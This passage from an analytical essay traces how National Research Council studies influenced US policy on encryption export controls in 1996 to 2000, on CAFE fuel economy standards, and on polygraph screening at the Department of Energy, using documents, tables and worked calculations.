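Reactions were split. Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* reprinted a statement from the Business Software Alliance, the lobby for the largest software companies: "The NRC panel has spoken, and we sincerely hope the administration is listening." Industry was less keen on handing over specifications. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security, said in Markoff's *White House Challenged on Data Security* (1996) that the next fight would be in Congress because "the Administration isn't going to give up easily."

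No law required the Clinton administration to answer the committee, but it did so within six weeks, in its *Administration Statement on Commercial Encryption Policy* (July 12, 1996). The administration agreed that controls should be relaxed but not eliminated, and that escrow was promising but not fully tested. It rejected the 56-bit recommendation outright. It also quoted the committee's remark that criminal use of encryption was a problem "for society as a whole" to support a policy the committee opposed.

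By September, administration officials had partly changed their minds about 56 bits. Their reasoning is in two memos that the CIA released in 2000, John Deutch's *Modifications to Encryption Proposal* (1996) and the longer memo it amended. Deutch, the director of central intelligence, proposed letting companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building key recovery. He told the President that industry wanted to export stronger products immediately and that the NRC report "supports industry's position". But to explain why the government had to act, he cited the risk of "unacceptable decontrol legislation from Congress" and the growth of foreign encryption. The Justice Department thought the plan too loose and wanted a law against importing encryption without key recovery. The White House science office argued unsuccessfully for making 56-bit exports permanent, which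 was closer to the committee's advice.

Vice President Al Gore announced the plan on October 1, 1996. It allowed 56-bit exports, as the NRC committee had recommended, but attached a time limit and a key recovery condition, both of which the committee had advised against. BIS's *Statement of the Vice President* (1996), the text kept by the Commerce Department's export bureau, overstated the match when it described the initiative as "broadly consistent" with the NRC's recommendations. In a 1997 letter to Senator Orrin Hatch, Dam explained that the committee had wanted 56-bit exports "without a time limit and without regard to key recovery", and that it had opposed using export controls to pressure industry into building recovery products.

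On December 30, 1996, the administration issued the rules, which moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the more lenient jurisdiction of the Commerce Department. For a while, though, some officials and lawmakers pushed for tighter controls. In September 1997 the FBI director, Louis Freeh, told a Senate subcommittee that manufacturers should have to build key recovery into products sold in the United States. Gore said this was the FBI's view, not a change of policy, but the House Intelligence Committee approved a similar amendment.

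The administration retreated in 1998. Commerce Secretary William Daley said the policy was right but its implementation was a failure. In September the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery, after a single review, to all but seven countries that it accused of supporting terrorism. It also allowed exports of stronger products to 46 countries if a third party had access to the keys or the readable text. The rules that followed in December eased sales to industries such as insurance and health care.

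In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would stop limiting encryption exports by key length. Under the rules of January 14, 2000, companies could sell retail encryption of any strength, without a license or key recovery, to any non-government customer outside the seven countries the United States listed as state sponsors of terrorism. They still had to submit products for a technical review and report where their exports went.

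### The final rules against the recommendations

The table leaves out two less disputed recommendations, on authentication and on the security of the telephone network.

| The committee's advice in 1996 | Position by January 2000 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on any encryption at home | No ban, despite Freeh's request | Yes, but already policy |
| Settle policy in open debate, with legislation where needed | Many hearings, no encryption law; Commerce settled it by rule | Partly |
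| Follow the market | No more use of export rules to push key recovery | Yes, after three years |
| Relax export controls but keep some | Reviews, reports, limits on sales to governments and a seven-country embargo remained | Yes |
| Easy export at 56 bits, with the limit rising over time | 56 bits from 1998, then no limit | Yes, and well beyond |
| Stronger products for approved companies that will provide readable text | Similar conditions in 1998, gone by 2000 | Overtaken |
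| Faster and clearer licensing | One review in place of a license for most sales | Largely |
| Test escrow inside government without promoting it | Tests, along with heavy promotion until 1998 | Only after promotion failed |
| Consider penalties for using encryption in a crime | Several bills included them; none passed | Considered, not enacted |
| More technical help for police and intelligence | The administration backed an FBI technical center | Partly, and the FBI had proposed it first |
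| A body to promote security in the private sector | Dam still saw no comprehensive framework in mid-1997 | Not by then |

This looks like a very good score, but several of the matches are weak evidence of influence. On exports, the government went well beyond the position of the National Research Council committee. In its chapter on options, the committee considered abolishing the controls and decided that this did "not seem reasonable in the short term". It also favored splitting encryption between the munitions list and the Commerce list. Within seven months the administration moved all commercial encryption to the Commerce list, as a "carrot" for industry, according to Deutch's memo. A 1994 House bill had already sought that move for mass-market software.

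The government met the committee's main demand, freeing 56-bit exports, just as the change stopped being worth much. It did so in September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had shown that it could break a 56-bit key with a machine costing less than $250,000. A later attempt using the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers took 22 hours and 15 minutes.

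### Would it have happened anyway?

Pressure from Congress is the best documented of the rival explanations. Three bills to remove most export controls were already pending when the committee reported, and Deutch named the threat of such legislation as a reason to act. By 1999 the main House bill, the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, had 257 co-sponsors, well over half the chamber. It might still have failed, because by July 23 five committees had approved five versions, some of which contradicted each other, and two versions gave the President more power to restrict exports. But a White House that opposed the bill had good reason to act before the House tried to reconcile them, and the administration announced in September that it was giving in.

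Lobbying helped win those co-sponsors. More than 100 companies and organizations, from Microsoft to the National Rifle Association, formed a coalition in March 1998 to lobby against the controls. A research institute estimated that year that the existing policy would cost the economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002, though the figure depends heavily on guesses about how fast electronic commerce would grow. Lobbying also explains why banks, insurers, health companies and online merchants got relief first, under the 1998 rules. Privacy groups complained that individual users gained little from those rules. The final rules satisfied the computer industry, but some of the privacy groups still objected.

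Foreign competition was the lobbyists' best argument. A 1997 survey by the company Trusted Information Systems found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. Two years later, researchers at George Washington University counted more than 800 from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. In 1998 Network Associates had a Swiss firm rebuild its 128-bit software from a printed book, which was legal to export even though the software was not. Key recovery also required other governments to cooperate, and they mostly didn't. In 1997 the OECD, a group of rich countries, neither endorsed nor rejected police access to keys. France, one of the few countries with compulsory escrow, later loosened its law. The committee had predicted much of this, but that doesn't show that its report caused the change in policy.

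The court case explains the treatment of source code very well but the rest of the outcome poorly. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics professor, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program, meaning the instructions as a programmer writes them. A federal judge ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech under the Constitution, and an appeals court upheld her ruling in May 1999. Other judges had ruled the opposite way in similar cases, and the government asked the appeals court to reconsider. The January 2000 rules then exempted source code that its authors published without charging royalties. This exemption, which was missing from an earlier draft of the rules, closely matches the lawsuit and doesn't match anything in the committee's recommendations. The lawsuit did not require the government to exempt commercial products, which were the ones that made money.

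The codebreaking machine's influence on policy is harder to judge. It ruined the case for 56 bits as a lasting limit, which helps explain why the government went further in 1999. It explains less about the 1998 changes, because Daley had called the policy's implementation a failure before anyone demonstrated the machine. The machine also damaged the committee's standing on technical forecasts. Dam had said 56 bits would be good enough for a decade, but that held for about two years. When volunteers first broke a DES message in 1997, with 14,000 computers and months of effort, he replied that this took a lot of work for one message and did not fundamentally change his view.

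### Where the study probably counted

People disagreed at the time about how much the report would matter. Fight-Censorship Dispatch's *Landmark Crypto Study Released* (1996) predicted that it would have a "sizeable wallop" in the Washington debate. David Banisar, a privacy advocate, was much bleaker about the whole period, writing in *Stopping Science* that the security agencies had been "successful in setting government policy" despite opposition from Congress and the public. His description fits 1996 and 1997 better than 2000. The Congressional Research Service history has one paragraph on the study in sixteen pages and does not mention it when explaining the final policy.

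The best evidence for influence is from the first fourteen months. Officials felt they had to answer the committee point by point in July 1996, and in October Gore claimed the committee's support for a plan that ignored its conditions. He probably would not have done so if nobody were reading the report. But the software lobby had long called 56 bits the minimum it needed, so that figure did not originate with the committee. Before the report came out, the administration had also suggested in a draft paper that it could loosen export controls in exchange for escrow. Without the study, something like the October offer would probably have appeared anyway, perhaps a little later or at a different key length.

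In July 1997 Dam told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the McCain-Kerrey bill, which would have promoted key recovery, mostly conflicted with the report. The bill died, but Dam's testimony was only part of the reason, since Freeh attacked the bill at the same hearing for being too permissive. Both sides' use of the report was mostly symbolic, which Weiss would not have objected to. In 1997 the House also passed a bill that called for a follow-up NRC study of the systems that certify who owns which key, a subject the committee had set aside as needing more work. The Senate never passed it.

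The evidence for the study's finding about secrecy is mixed. Eight congressional committees held hearings on encryption in 1997 and 1998, much of the argument took place in public, and nobody seems to have shown that a particular secret should have changed the result. But the draft executive order attached to Deutch's memo stated that letting courts or the public examine whether foreign products were available would expose classified information. In both 1997 and 1999, the House committees that rewrote the export bill to favor the agencies were those responsible for intelligence and the armed forces, whose members had presumably heard more of the secrets than other House members.

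## The 2002 fuel economy study

The fuel economy study examined a policy that Congress itself had frozen, whereas the encryption study examined one that the administration was defending. For six budget years, Congress barred the regulator from changing the mileage standards for new vehicles, and in the law that imposed the sixth year, it asked the NRC whether the standards worked. The NRC released an early version of its report in July 2001 and the final version in 2002. Within six years, the report's main idea for redesigning the standards was federal law. The report had much less effect on how strict the standards were, which the committee had deliberately left to politicians.

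### Fleet averages and the freeze

Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards date from a 1975 law that followed the first oil crisis. They apply to the average across each manufacturer's sales, not to individual vehicles, with separate averages for cars and for "light trucks", which include pickups, minivans and sport utility vehicles (SUVs). The average is harmonic, based on fuel burned per mile, so a company that sells one 20-mpg vehicle and one 40-mpg vehicle averages 26.7 mpg, not 30. Until July 2025, companies that fell short owed a penalty.

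Congress set the car standard, which reached 27.5 mpg in 1985. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, set the truck standard, which stood at 20.7 mpg by the late 1990s. By then many families were buying SUVs to use as cars, and these counted toward the lower truck standard.

Starting with fiscal year 1996, Congress added a rider, an unrelated condition attached to a spending bill, to the department's annual budget. *Light Truck Average Fuel Economy Standard, Model Year 1999*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency, quotes the rider as barring the department from spending money on any standard that "differs from" the existing one. The law still required NHTSA to issue a truck standard for every model year at least 18 months in advance. Because issuing a standard costs money, NHTSA (1997) concluded that it could only reissue the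 old number.

The SUV boom made the freeze harder to defend. Concern about the boom led Congress to request a study (Congressional Research Service, 2003), and Senate negotiators on the 2001 budget insisted on it (Congressional Research Service, 2002). This looks like a trade in which one side kept the freeze for another year and the other got a study.

### The committee and its deadline

Congress asked how the standards had affected safety, jobs, consumers and different carmakers, and wanted the answer by July 1, 2001. The committee first met in early February, so it had less than five months to write a draft for review. Paul Portney of Resources for the Future, an economics research institute in Washington, chaired it. The other 12 members included engine specialists, economists, a former congressman and Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers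 fund.

*Effectiveness and Impact of Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Standards* credited the program, along with high fuel prices and carmakers' own cost-cutting, with improving mileage since the 1970s. The National Research Council committee estimated that without this improvement the country would have been burning about 2.8 million more barrels of oil a day, or 14 percent of its consumption. The standards mattered most after gasoline prices began to fall in the early 1980s, because they kept mileage from falling too. But mileage also stopped rising. From 1985 on, carmakers used continued gains in engine and transmission efficiency to sell vehicles that were 20 percent heavier and accelerated 25 percent faster.

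To estimate how much fuel economy could improve, the committee listed technologies that were already on sale or close to it, from low-friction oil to engines that shut off at red lights. It estimated ranges of fuel savings and costs for each, multiplying suppliers' prices by 1.4 to approximate what buyers would pay. It then added the technologies one by one to ten types of vehicle until the next gain in mileage would cost more than the fuel it saved. The early version called this point "break-even".

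### One technology through the calculation

For example, the committee estimated that cylinder deactivation, which shuts off some of an engine's cylinders when the driver needs little power, would cut fuel use by 3 to 6 percent and add $112 to $252 to a vehicle's price.

A midsize SUV of the time was rated at 21.0 mpg. The committee lowered that to 20.3 to allow for the weight of future safety equipment and assumed that drivers would get 15 percent less than that on real roads, which comes to about 5.8 gallons per 100 miles. Cylinder deactivation saves 4.5 percent of that at the midpoint of the range, or about 0.26 gallons per 100 miles.

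The National Academies' chapter *Impact of a More Fuel-Efficient Fleet* assumes that an SUV is driven 15,600 miles in its first year and 4.5 percent less each year after that, and that gasoline costs $1.50 a gallon. It considers two ways buyers might value fuel savings. In the first, they count savings over the vehicle's whole 14-year life but discount later savings because they want a 12 percent return on their money, so about 165,000 miles of driving count as roughly 85,000. In the second, they count three years of savings at full value and ignore the rest.

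| | 14 years, 12% return | 3 years, no discount |
|---|---|---|
| Miles that count | about 85,000 | about 45,000 |
| Gallons saved | 222 | 117 |
| Value at $1.50 a gallon | $333 | $175 |
| Midpoint cost | $182 | $182 |
| Worth adding? | Yes | Just misses |

Whether the part pays for itself therefore depends on how long the buyer will wait to recover its cost, and heavily on the engineering estimates. If it saves only 3 percent and costs $252, it doesn't pay for itself even over 14 years.

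The results for whole vehicles varied just as much. Counting 14 years of fuel savings, the National Academies chapter put the best mileage for a midsize SUV at 28.0 mpg, which would add $1,254 to the vehicle's cost and save $2,057 in fuel. Counting only three years, it put the best mileage at 22.7 mpg. Neither figure includes the benefit to society of burning less oil, which the committee valued separately at about 30 cents a gallon.

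The committee insisted that these estimates were not recommended targets, but people read them that way. The Congressional Research Service summarized the study as finding that light trucks and SUVs could improve by more than 40 percent at costs owners would recover. In the final tables, the average estimate exceeds 40 percent only for large SUVs, at 42 percent, and is 25 percent for small SUVs. The name of the calculation, "break-even", also confused readers because it suggests that the whole package only just pays for itself, when only the last small improvement does. The committee renamed it "cost-efficient".

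In August 2001, General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and their trade association told the National Research Council that parts of the engineering analysis violated the conservation of energy because the committee had counted some savings twice. The committee held a public meeting in October and responded in *Technology and Economic Analysis in the Prepublication Version of the Report* (January 2002). It corrected some data errors, which lowered its averages slightly, and dropped the upper and lower bounds from its technology charts. It admitted that it might have overestimated the combined savings of its most ambitious packages. It had time to simulate only one vehicle, the midsize SUV, and found that its most optimistic figure exceeded an aggressive development target by less than 10 percent. It rejected the claim about conservation of energy and said the industry had provided no independent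 analysis to support it.

### The dispute over deaths

Carmakers had met the early standards partly by making cars smaller and lighter, and 11 of the 13 committee members concluded that this had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 additional traffic deaths in 1993.

The estimate rests on a 1997 NHTSA study by Charles Kahane. He found that taking 100 pounds off the average car would have added about 300 deaths in 1993, while taking 100 pounds off the average light truck would have prevented about 30, since lighter trucks do less harm to the people they hit. Between 1976 and 1993, the average car on the road became about 700 pounds lighter and the average light truck about 300 pounds lighter. At Kahane's rates, the lighter cars added about 2,100 deaths and the lighter trucks prevented about 100, for a net increase of around 2,000. The range reflects the statistical uncertainty in his figures. As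 with the fuel savings, the standards caused only part of the increase in deaths, because high gasoline prices had also pushed carmakers toward smaller cars.

Two members dissented on this point alone. David Greene, a transportation researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Maryann Keller, an auto industry analyst, thought better mileage might have had no effect on deaths. Their best argument was that in a collision between two vehicles, the danger to the people in the lighter one depends on the difference in weight, so making every vehicle lighter by the same proportion shouldn't add deaths. Greene and Keller used Kahane's own model to calculate the effect of a 10 percent cut across the board. They found 16 more deaths a year in all crashes that involved another road user, which is statistically indistinguishable from none. The other 830 deaths came from single-vehicle crashes, in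 which a vehicle rolled over or hit something like a tree.

They doubted those 830 because NHTSA's own crash tests and rollover measurements showed no link between a vehicle's weight and its performance. They suspected that Kahane's model reflected differences among drivers, since young people tend to drive small cars. An earlier NRC panel had reviewed a draft of Kahane's study and declined to endorse its numbers for similar reasons. Kahane also couldn't separate the effect of weight from that of size, which matters if carmakers can use lighter materials without shrinking the car.

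The majority replied that Kahane had dealt with many of these objections in his final version, and that his results held up when he varied the assumptions about drivers. Their case also had some support from carmakers, who told the committee that they would meet much higher standards partly by cutting weight. Greene and Keller were right that the estimate was less certain than its narrow range suggests, but they didn't show that it was wrong. Everyone on the committee agreed that NHTSA should do more research.

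The disagreement was mostly about the past. The whole committee accepted that carmakers could improve mileage in future without making vehicles smaller, and the majority thought that making only the heaviest ones lighter might even save lives. Charles Lave, an economist on the committee, could therefore write in *A New CAFE* that the committee had concluded that "significant, cost-effective, safety-enhancing improvements were possible".

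### From the rider to the 2007 law

The freeze ended in mid-December 2001, less than five months after the NRC released the study, according to NHTSA's *Automotive Fuel Economy Program*. That timing makes the study look more influential than it was, because Congress was being asked to let NHTSA start work on new standards before the findings were published. Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta made that request on July 10, almost three weeks before the release, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *US Transportation department wants to research auto fuel efficiency* (2001). On July 16, seven Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, including its chairman, asked for the same thing.

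The study may have influenced policy even before its release. President Bush had already announced that it would be an important factor in his energy policy. A freeze on fuel economy standards is awkward to defend while awaiting expert advice on what to do next, and the administration could ask to end it without committing to a specific new standard.

Both sides cited the study in the Senate's 2002 debate over fuel economy standards, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Senators voted 62 to 38 to leave new standards to NHTSA, then 56 to 44 to keep the standard for pickups at 20.7 mpg, but the energy bill they were debating never became law. In 2003 NHTSA used its existing powers to raise the truck standard in steps, reaching 22.2 mpg for model year 2007. When it proposed that increase, NHTSA also said it would consider changing the program's structure, consistent with the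 study committee's recommendations.

The structural idea was to tie each vehicle's fuel economy target to an attribute such as its weight. Under a single average target, a carmaker can comply by selling more small cars, but this doesn't work if small vehicles have tougher targets than large ones. The committee recommended only that the government consider such a system, and thought the idea needed more investigation than the committee could do in five months.

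In April 2006, NHTSA adopted a rule for light trucks, *Average Fuel Economy Standards for Light Trucks Model Years 2008–2011* (2006), that bases each vehicle's target on its "footprint", roughly the area between its four wheels. These targets were optional at first and compulsory from model year 2011, when NHTSA expected the truck average to reach 24.0 mpg. NHTSA also moved its assumptions about how fast carmakers could add new technology closer to the committee's.

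The choice of footprint departed from the weight-based system the committee had sketched. It also accommodates both sides of the argument over deaths. Carmakers gain nothing by shrinking a vehicle, which the majority had worried about, but they can still make it lighter with better materials, which Greene and Keller thought might be harmless.

In November 2007 an appeals court overturned the rule because NHTSA hadn't analyzed greenhouse gases carefully enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Automobile and Light Truck Fuel Economy*. A month later the Energy Independence and Security Act made attribute-based standards compulsory for cars as well as trucks, and required a combined average of at least 35 mpg by 2020. The act also let carmakers trade credits, so a company that beat its target could sell its surplus to one that missed. The committee had wanted credit trading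 even more than attribute-based targets. Congress also followed the committee's recommendation to phase out the extra credit for vehicles that could run on ethanol but seldom did. It ignored the advice to stop counting domestic and imported cars separately, and it didn't raise the gasoline tax, although the committee had called it inconsistent to demand efficient cars while insisting on cheap fuel.

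The design of the standards is the best evidence of the study's influence. NHTSA cited the recommendation while the decision was still open, and the final design matches it in substance. NHTSA's 2009 rule begins its history of the reform when the Academy "called for reforming and increasing CAFE standards". That slightly overstates the committee's position. The committee said that the government should push mileage beyond what the market would produce, but took no position on the level. NHTSA also dropped the committee's hedges when it summarized the safety finding, saying that big increases without attribute-based targets would harm safety.

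### Reviews on a schedule

The 2007 act required the Department of Transportation to commission a new Academy assessment of fuel-saving technology. It also required updates every five years through 2025, which is unusual for a technology study. NHTSA had asked for an update of the 2002 technology list that same year, which led to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Fuel Economy Technologies for Light-Duty Vehicles* (2011). A second review followed in 2015. The third, the National Academies' *Assessment of Technologies for Improving Light-Duty Vehicle Fuel Economy* (2021), covers 2025 to 2035.

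These reviews gave regulators an outside check on the costs and savings they used in their models. The 2015 committee went further and examined NHTSA's method for setting standards. It also expected new vehicles to be lighter and safer by the end of the 2020s, a combination that the majority in 2002 had thought hard to achieve. The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, which campaigns for higher standards, called the 2015 review "strong evidence of the soundness" of the targets through 2025. ACEEE (2015) cited the Honda Accord, in which a package of new technologies cut fuel use between 2008 and 2014 by 24 percent more than regulators had projected.

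The act didn't require NHTSA to follow the reviews or explain why it hadn't, so the reviews could not settle how strict the standards should be. Better cost estimates for parts such as transmissions had little to do with the Trump administration's decision in 2020 to cut the planned increases to 1.5 percent a year, or with the Biden administration's decision in 2022 to raise them to 8 percent or more.

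### Oil prices, parties and the penalty

Oil prices explain much of why standards began to rise in the 2000s. NHTSA cited the sharp price increases of the previous few years when it issued the 2006 rule. Higher prices also change the results of the committee's calculations. At $2.50 a gallon in 1999 dollars, roughly what drivers paid in the summer of 2006, cylinder deactivation saves about $290 in three years, well above its $182 cost, so it would appeal even to a buyer who counts only three years of savings. Expensive gasoline gave Congress a reason to act, but it can't explain why the new standards depended on footprint, since Congress could have raised the old flat average instead.

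Party control explains little about the changes up to 2006, since a Republican Congress imposed the freeze and a Republican administration asked to end it and later issued the footprint rule. Party control explains more about 2007, when Democrats had just taken both houses, though President Bush had also asked for higher standards and signed the act. From 2020 on, it explains the level of the standards better than anything the Academies published does.

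In July 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which passed without a Democratic vote, cut the penalty for missing a CAFE standard to zero. That December, NHTSA proposed lowering the average for model year 2031 from about 50 mpg to 34.5, and ending credit trading between companies.

The zero penalty was a small part of a huge tax law, but it undid much of the committee's work. Carmakers are still legally required to meet a footprint-based standard, but they owe nothing if they miss it. They also have no reason to buy credits from competitors, so the trading system lost its purpose before NHTSA proposed to end it.

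## The 2003 polygraph study

Congress went further with the polygraph than it had with fuel economy. It ordered the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to write new rules that took the study into account. The department first proposed to keep its program almost as it was. By 2006 it had dropped most routine testing, but it kept some random testing, though the study committee had found little scientific support for it.

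### What the machine records

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers yes-or-no questions. The examiner compares the person's reactions to relevant questions with their reactions to comparison questions, and treats stronger reactions to the relevant ones as a sign of deception. But according to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), honest people can react in the same way, for instance because they are afraid that the examiner won't believe them.

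Screening questions are also vaguer than questions about a specific event. After an event, an investigator can ask "Did you take the file home yesterday?" and both people know what would make the answer true. In screening, there is no event, so examiners ask whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person. Someone who once said a little too much at a conference may not know whether that counts.

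### How screening reached the laboratories

In 1998 intelligence evidence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the department's laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory. Prosecutors charged him with 59 felonies over his handling of classified information, but never with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one of the felonies.

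President Clinton directed the Department of Energy to consider polygraphs, and in March 1999 it began screening about 800 people. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* then made screening compulsory for everyone with access to "high-risk programs", about 13,000 people. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said that December that testing 800 would be enough. Congress extended the requirement the next year, and the program could then have reached more than 20,000 people, each tested every five years.

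Senator Jeff Bingaman, who was skeptical of polygraph testing, proposed in October 1999 that the National Academy of Sciences examine the science behind it. He represented New Mexico, home to two of the three weapons laboratories. He described his proposal at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003). The Department of Energy signed the contract in November 2000. Work on the $860,000 study started two months later, according to AntiPolygraph.org's *National Academy of Sciences Polygraph Review*, a page on a site that campaigns against the test.

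### 57 studies, none of them of real screening

Stephen Fienberg, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee, which reviewed the research on whether polygraph tests are valid and reliable, particularly for screening employees. The committee released its report in October 2002, although the published book is dated 2003.

The committee used 57 studies to measure accuracy. All concerned specific incidents, and most were laboratory experiments in which volunteers lied about a mock crime and had little to lose. Four were closer to screening because examiners asked generic questions after the mock crime. One of the four tested the department's own question format, and accuracy was about the same as in the other laboratory studies. But these volunteers had one recent, definite thing to lie about. The committee found only one field study of actual screening, which was flawed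 and pointed to lower accuracy.

Most of the relevant research fell below the standard federal science agencies normally require to fund a study. Results also varied widely between studies, so the committee declined to give a single accuracy figure. It concluded that tests about specific incidents could separate lying from truth-telling "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", and that screening was almost certainly less accurate. The American Polygraph Association, the examiners' trade body, cites 80 research projects with accuracy of 80 to 98 percent, but concedes that most of these also studied specific events.

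The CIA has claimed that classified research shows the polygraph is accurate enough. The encryption committee had faced a similar "if you knew what we knew" argument, and could examine it more thoroughly than Fienberg's committee could. Fienberg's committee asked federal agencies for any secret research on countermeasures, the tricks people use to beat the test, and learned of none. It thought trained spies might well be able to use such tricks.

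### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a fairly good test fails at screening when spies are rare. To show why, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an "accuracy index" of 0.90. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar reacts more strongly than a randomly chosen honest person, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. The committee thought 0.90 was higher than anyone could expect from the polygraph.

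The examiner must also decide how strong a reaction counts as failing. A strict threshold catches most spies but fails more loyal employees than a lenient one does.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who fail for each spy caught | about 200 | about 20 |

At the strict threshold, 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of loyal employees fail. A spy is five times as likely to fail, but there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, so about 200 loyal employees fail for each spy caught. Someone who fails therefore has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy.

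The lenient threshold gives the right answer for more than 99.5 percent of employees, but passing everybody without a test would be right for 99.9 percent. The lenient threshold also lets eight of the ten spies keep their access.

An appendix to the study, from the National Academies Press, shows how the result changes with the rarity of spies and the quality of the test. These are the numbers of innocent people who fail for each spy caught, at a threshold that catches half of the spies:

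| Share of spies among those tested | Accuracy index 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 232 | 411 |
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 23 | 41 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The bottom row resembles an investigation. If a file disappears and only ten people could have taken it, a polygraph is a reasonable source of leads, even though it was useless for screening.

Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a better second test for patients who test positive. No such test exists for spies, and Fienberg told the senators that a second polygraph wasn't good enough. His committee concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening in federal agencies."

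Fienberg sometimes slightly overstated the point. He told the Senate that anyone who failed the department's test had more than a 99 percent chance of being truthful. That is right for the strict threshold in his committee's example, but he also said that the program produced few false alarms, which fits the lenient one. At the lenient threshold the figure is 95 percent, and it exceeds 99 percent only if spies are rarer than about 1 in 5,000.

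### An order to take the study into account

In December 2001, while the committee was still working, Congress required the Department of Energy to respond to the committee's review. The U.S. Code's *Department of Energy counterintelligence polygraph program* directed the Secretary of Energy to create a "new counterintelligence polygraph program" and to "take into account the results" of the review when writing the program's rules. The department had six months from receiving the review to propose those rules.

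Senator Pete Domenici, also of New Mexico, wrote the provision with Bingaman. In a press release that AntiPolygraph.org reprinted as *Sen. Pete Domenici Assails DOE Polygraph Screening* (2003), his office later described the provision as requiring a program "based on the conclusions" of the Academy. The enacted law was weaker. It also required the department to have some kind of polygraph program, whatever the committee concluded, and stated that the program's purpose was to reduce leaks of classified information.

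The department met the deadline, proposing on April 14, 2003, to keep the existing rules. Secretary Spencer Abraham cited the war on terrorism and the military operations in Iraq. He argued that the program was already consistent with the study because a failed test only triggered further investigation. Domenici replied the same day that security concerns did not justify continuing a program that had been "studied and found wanting". Public comments were mostly critical, and laboratory managers worried about morale and recruitment. Fienberg later said that the proposal had paid "only lip service" to the committee's conclusions.

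Abraham asked his deputy, Kyle McSlarrow, to review the policy. On September 4, 2003, McSlarrow told Domenici's committee that he recommended cutting compulsory screening from potentially more than 20,000 people to about 4,500, mainly those with regular access to the most sensitive secrets. About 6,000 others would be eligible for random tests, though only a small share would take one in any year. Nobody would lose access to secrets solely because of a test result. Domenici had learned of the change only the night before.

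### Why the department kept some screening

McSlarrow's first reason was that people confess. He said that screening at other agencies had exposed job applicants sent by foreign governments, and that employees had admitted to passing secrets or planning espionage. The committee accepted that people make such admissions, but Fienberg said it had heard only anecdotes and never received written records that it could check. The committee also knew of no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a working polygraph than with an inactive machine they believe is working.

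Fienberg cited an example from the department's own history. In the 1940s its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, screened thousands of people at its Oak Ridge site, and nine confessed to stealing nuclear material. Fienberg said closer examination showed that the thefts had never happened. The commission ended the program in 1953 after a Senate outcry and a critical review by scientists who favored the polygraph. McSlarrow said he had not looked at that decision.

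His other main reason was deterrence. The committee had written that screening "may be useful" for deterring violations and that random tests probably deter better than predictable ones, and the department based its random testing on those remarks. Fienberg answered that there was no scientific evidence of a deterrent effect, and that committee members' views ranged from believing in one to thinking there was none. McSlarrow admitted that nobody knew whether the tests deterred anyone, and that any effect would shrink as people learned how weak the test was. Bingaman suspected that the polygraph deterred as many good scientists as spies from joining the laboratories.

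McSlarrow also compared a failed test to an anonymous tip, which investigators follow up without assuming it's true. This is his most reasonable argument because it addresses the unfair dismissal of innocent people, though it doesn't address the spies who pass. Fienberg doubted that a tip would set off the "full-bore" investigation that McSlarrow planned for failed tests, and the committee worried more that officials would relax other precautions around anyone who had passed.

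McSlarrow's preferred reading of the committee's conclusion, that it ruled out only decisions based on the polygraph alone, is too narrow. The committee did advise agencies to use failed tests only to trigger investigations, but that advice was conditional on their screening at all. When Bingaman asked whether the department was still using the polygraph for screening that the evidence did not support, Fienberg said yes.

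### The 2006 rule

The formal version of McSlarrow's plan, the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2005), came out in January 2005, a year later than he had predicted. Ten people or groups sent comments, and only one supported the department's reliance on the polygraph.

The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), the final rule, went further. Applicants for the most sensitive jobs, and people already in them, would now have their files reviewed, and reviewed again every five years. They would take a polygraph only if there were signs of an undisclosed foreign tie, a specific incident prompted it, another agency whose work they were joining demanded it, or they were randomly selected. The department refused to abandon the test altogether, saying that Congress had required it by law to have a polygraph program.

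The Congressional Research Service describes the rule as ending screening "without specific cause", but the rule still allowed random selection. The figures usually compared, more than 20,000 people under the old program and between 2,000 and 2,500 tested in 2006–2007, are not directly comparable. The first counts everyone the old program could have reached over five years, or about 4,000 a year. According to Fienberg's account, the department never tested that many because it suspended the policy in 2001 to wait for the study. The new total was about three times the 800 that Richardson had thought sufficient in 1999.

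### What moved the department

McSlarrow gave unusually direct evidence of influence. "The NAS study moved me," he told Bingaman, though "probably not as far as the NAS would want me to go." The random tests and the limits on using results both trace to passages in the report that the department cited before it decided.

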